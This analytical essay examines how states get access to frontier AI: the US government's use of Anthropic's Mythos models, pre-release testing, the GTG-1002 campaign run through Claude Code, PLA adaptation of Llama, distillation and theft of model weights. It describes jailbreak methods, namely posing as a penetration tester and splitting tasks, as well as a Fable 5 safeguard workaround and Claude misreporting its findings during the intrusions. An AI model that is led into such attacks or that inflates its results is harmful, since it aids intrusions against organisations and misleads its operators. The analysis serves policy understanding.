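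On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to a Politico story cited in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026), agencies were quietly getting round the ban by April, and CAISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's advanced AI model. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story.

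Access depended more on contacts and exemptions than on need. In late April the NSA and CAISI had Mythos, but CISA, which protects civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that by May the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and fix flaws in government systems while planning to phase out Anthropic's other products.

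### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and a stronger version, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, whose *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

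The only detailed account of the reason is Anthropic's own. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says the letter gave no specifics, but that it understood officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the flaws the model found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Officials were also worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

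DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer model because of the order. One department's decision had therefore removed a hacking tool from an intelligence agency in another department, which could not have happened with a model the NSA owned and ran itself.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions. Critics objected that outsiders didn't know how officials had chosen them. All restrictions ended on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future models, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. The Commerce Department kept the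 right to reconsider. Without buying anything, a government can use its power to block sales to gain influence over a model and early knowledge of its successors.

### Spying and military use

The best-supported report of intelligence use concerns testing. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, citing the general who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* includes a more modest account that an anonymous official gave the Associated Press. The official said Mythos had found some flaws within hours in an exercise run with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time.

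The official's version is safer to rely on, because Warner was repeating what he had heard, and finding a vulnerability is much easier than breaking in undetected. In both accounts, an intelligence exercise used Mythos against highly secure systems and found at least one vulnerability.

There is less evidence of attacks on foreign networks. Shortly before the June order, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot notes that it was unclear whether Mythos was used in any live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story. The agency was exempt from the Pentagon's ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's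 Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, relays an August New York Times report that described more cautious use. It said the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, to check American military networks and look for possible weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian infrastructure. A former senior official called giving up the model "unilateral disarmament". Searching for weaknesses is preparation for an attack, so the two reports are compatible, but neither shows that the NSA has used Mythos to break into anything.

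If the reports about the engineers are right, the NSA has combined private access with secret adaptation. People conflate these two claims with a third when they say states hold hidden AI. The public knows which model Anthropic started with, but not how much better the adapted version is.

The military has found it harder to end ordinary use of Claude than the terms of the ban suggested. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and command software by 1 September, but a month later it told them to wait. The military says it has replaced Claude with other models in almost all uses. A federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two blacklistings of Anthropic on 25 September, so the order to remove the company's products from military systems still stands.

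Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks with the company had collapsed. It also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic forbids. His statement does not rule out the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's models.

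### What officials see before a release

The US government also gets access to models through safety testing. In August 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the body now called CAISI test its models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, as Anthropic (2025) told Congress. The agreement was voluntary, and so is the framework Trump ordered in June 2026, which lets developers offer a model to the government up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners. By the end of that month, Meta was the only large American developer without a testing agreement.

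Testers can measure a model with its safeguards off to learn what a determined attacker could do with it. They can also attack the safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get round its refusals, and none found a method that worked for a wide range of hacking tasks. Officials learn from such tests what a new model can do, perhaps a month before its release, but the government does not get a copy of the parameters or the methods used to produce them.

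Safety testing can overlap with access for spying. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department set up a task force on AI and national security that included the Pentagon and the NSA. What the department's testers learned could therefore reach intelligence officers, which may be one reason foreign governments distrust the arrangement.

The framework applies only when a company plans a release, so the 30 days never begin for a model built only for the company's own researchers. Even when the 30 days do begin, the model may have been in use inside the company for half a year. AI Frontiers argues that these internal models are the first to develop dangerous abilities, and that companies should tell the government what their best ones can do and let CAISI test them earlier. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic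 risk from internal use. The companies write both the assessments and the summaries, so the disclosures involve no independent test.

According to Antipov, the new American checks cover closed frontier models but not open-weight ones, including those from China. CAISI can test foreign open-weight models only once they are publicly available.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Governments can also use a company's model without its consent. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft named five hacking groups, linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, that had used OpenAI's models for routine work such as translation, research and debugging code.

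In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious operation that it had detected in September. It found that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. The group's operators deceived Claude by posing as a security firm testing a client's defences and by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

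Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but did not publish the evidence. Several security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces companies normally share, such as network addresses or samples of the attackers' files. Others use these traces to check an attribution and look for the same intruders. Some researchers also doubted the 80–90% figure, since skilled attackers have used automated tools for decades. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments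 would regulate open models out of existence.

The criticism casts more doubt on the attribution than on the account of the misuse. Anthropic could read the group's instructions to Claude on its own servers, and a company has only limited reason to announce that spies fooled its product. The misuse is therefore well supported, though not independently proven. Logs alone are seldom enough to establish who employed the operators, so the Chinese state's role remains an allegation, though one made by a company with good access to the facts.

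GTG-1002 used a commercial model that any customer could buy, so it had no hidden AI capability. Its operation stayed hidden only until Anthropic noticed it. To avoid being noticed by a provider, later groups can run an open-weight model on their own machines. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as Opus 4.5 in Britain's longest published network test. Opus 4.5 is newer than any Claude model available to GTG-1002 in September 2025.

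### Military use of open-weight models

Chinese army researchers have documented their use of an American open-weight model in a published paper. In June 2024, six authors, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions about military intelligence. They built it by further training a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

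Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. Meta said that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was spending so much on its own AI. It was right about that model, which was small and well behind the frontier, and a research paper about ChatBIT doesn't show that any military unit used it. ChatBIT matters more as a public example of how a few researchers can adapt a free model using data that outsiders lack.

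The PLA now has less need of American models. DeepSeek appeared often in its 2025 procurement notices, and a team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based planner could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. These are the team's own figures, and speed is weak evidence that the plans were good. In both cases, the state paid nothing for the starting model.

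### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation moves capability between companies, and a state benefits from it only indirectly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on those exchanges. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek since January 2025.

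These remain allegations by Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse and have not published the account records. But mass querying through false accounts would leave plenty of traces on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so they are in a good position to know that it happened. They know much less about what the Chinese companies did with the answers.

If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, an assumption for illustration, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. But answers from a stronger model are most useful in the later stages of training, which need far less data, and worked solutions to hard problems are expensive to produce by other means. The exchanges could therefore have saved MiniMax a good deal of work, though DeepSeek's 150,000 can hardly explain its success.

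A follower that distils a model still has to pay for its own base model and chips, and the resulting imitation is weakest in areas where the follower didn't query the original. Someone who steals the original's parameters avoids both problems.

### Stealing the parameters

Anyone who copies the files containing a model's parameters has the model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up two terabytes, which would fit on one portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, it would take 18 or 19 days, giving defenders far longer to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic.

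RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the standard analysis of the risk that a model's weights will be stolen. It lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and ranks attackers in five classes by their resources. The fourth class covers a leading spy agency's ordinary operations, each with about 100 people and up to $10 million. The fifth covers its highest-priority operations, each with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

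The five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers. A company at level 3 should be able to stop most criminal gangs and insiders, and one at level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the best agencies. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would need years of work and government help. AI Frontiers reports that Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 claimed alignment with level 2, but that nobody can say exactly where the companies stand. If level 2 is typical, a serious state operation would have a good chance of succeeding.

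No public evidence shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's parameters, but there have been lesser breaches. In 2023 a hacker with no known link to a government got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. That same year, someone posted the parameters of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China.

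The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft, and a company or agency that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. The Mythos episode suggests that a thief would not always need to attack the developer. Running a model for dozens of partners, or in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, increases the number of places and people that must be secured, though encryption on the chips can make the model harder to copy.

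The value of a stolen model depends on when it is taken. AI Frontiers points out that a state has to steal an internal model to reach the frontier, because a developer is already working on its next model by the time it releases one publicly. Someone who copied Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had about four months with it before GLM-5.3 came close to matching it at developing attacks. That is a long time for an agency that wants to enter foreign networks and stay there, but a short time for a country that wants to lead in AI.

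### What this does to the comparison of budgets

The table sets out roughly what a state pays for each route and what could end its access.

| Route | State of the evidence | What the state pays | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to a company's model | Proven for the United States; use in attacks alleged | A contract, or nothing | A dispute, a court or another department |
| Misuse of a commercial model | Misuse well attested; state's role alleged | Subscriptions and operators | The company closes the accounts |
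| Adapting an open-weight model | Proven for PLA researchers | Staff, data and some chips | Nothing, but the model ages |
| Training on a rival's answers | Alleged, and by companies | Access fees and most of the cost of a model | The company blocks the accounts |
| Theft of parameters | Feasible; no public case | Up to $1 billion by RAND's scale, plus chips | Nothing, but the model ages |

Published contracts show little of this early access. The Congressional Research Service found in October 2026 that the only federal contract with Anthropic in the government's public spending database was a State Department award of $18,960. A separate Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. An analyst judging American hacking capability from the database would conclude that the government had bought almost no Anthropic AI in the year when the NSA was testing the company's most powerful model.

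Theft would be the cheapest way for a state to get a frontier model that no company will give it. If each copy of the stolen model needed a couple of million dollars' worth of hardware, as Kimi K3 does, the hardware for 50 copies would cost about $100 million. If the theft itself cost $1 billion, the total would be $1.1 billion. A secret programme to match the largest training run of 2025 would cost $7 billion, more than six times as much. The stolen model would also be newer, since it would date from 2026.

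But the $7 billion programme produces people who can train the next model, and stealing a model does not. A state that relies on other people's models has to steal again, or keep the company's goodwill, every few months. The spending gap of 8 to 20 times between the four American companies and the Chinese state is therefore a fairly good guide to who can keep producing frontier models, but a poor guide to who can use one for a particular attack. For an attack, the state contributes skilled operators, secret data and knowledge of the target, which intelligence agencies already pay for under other budget headings.
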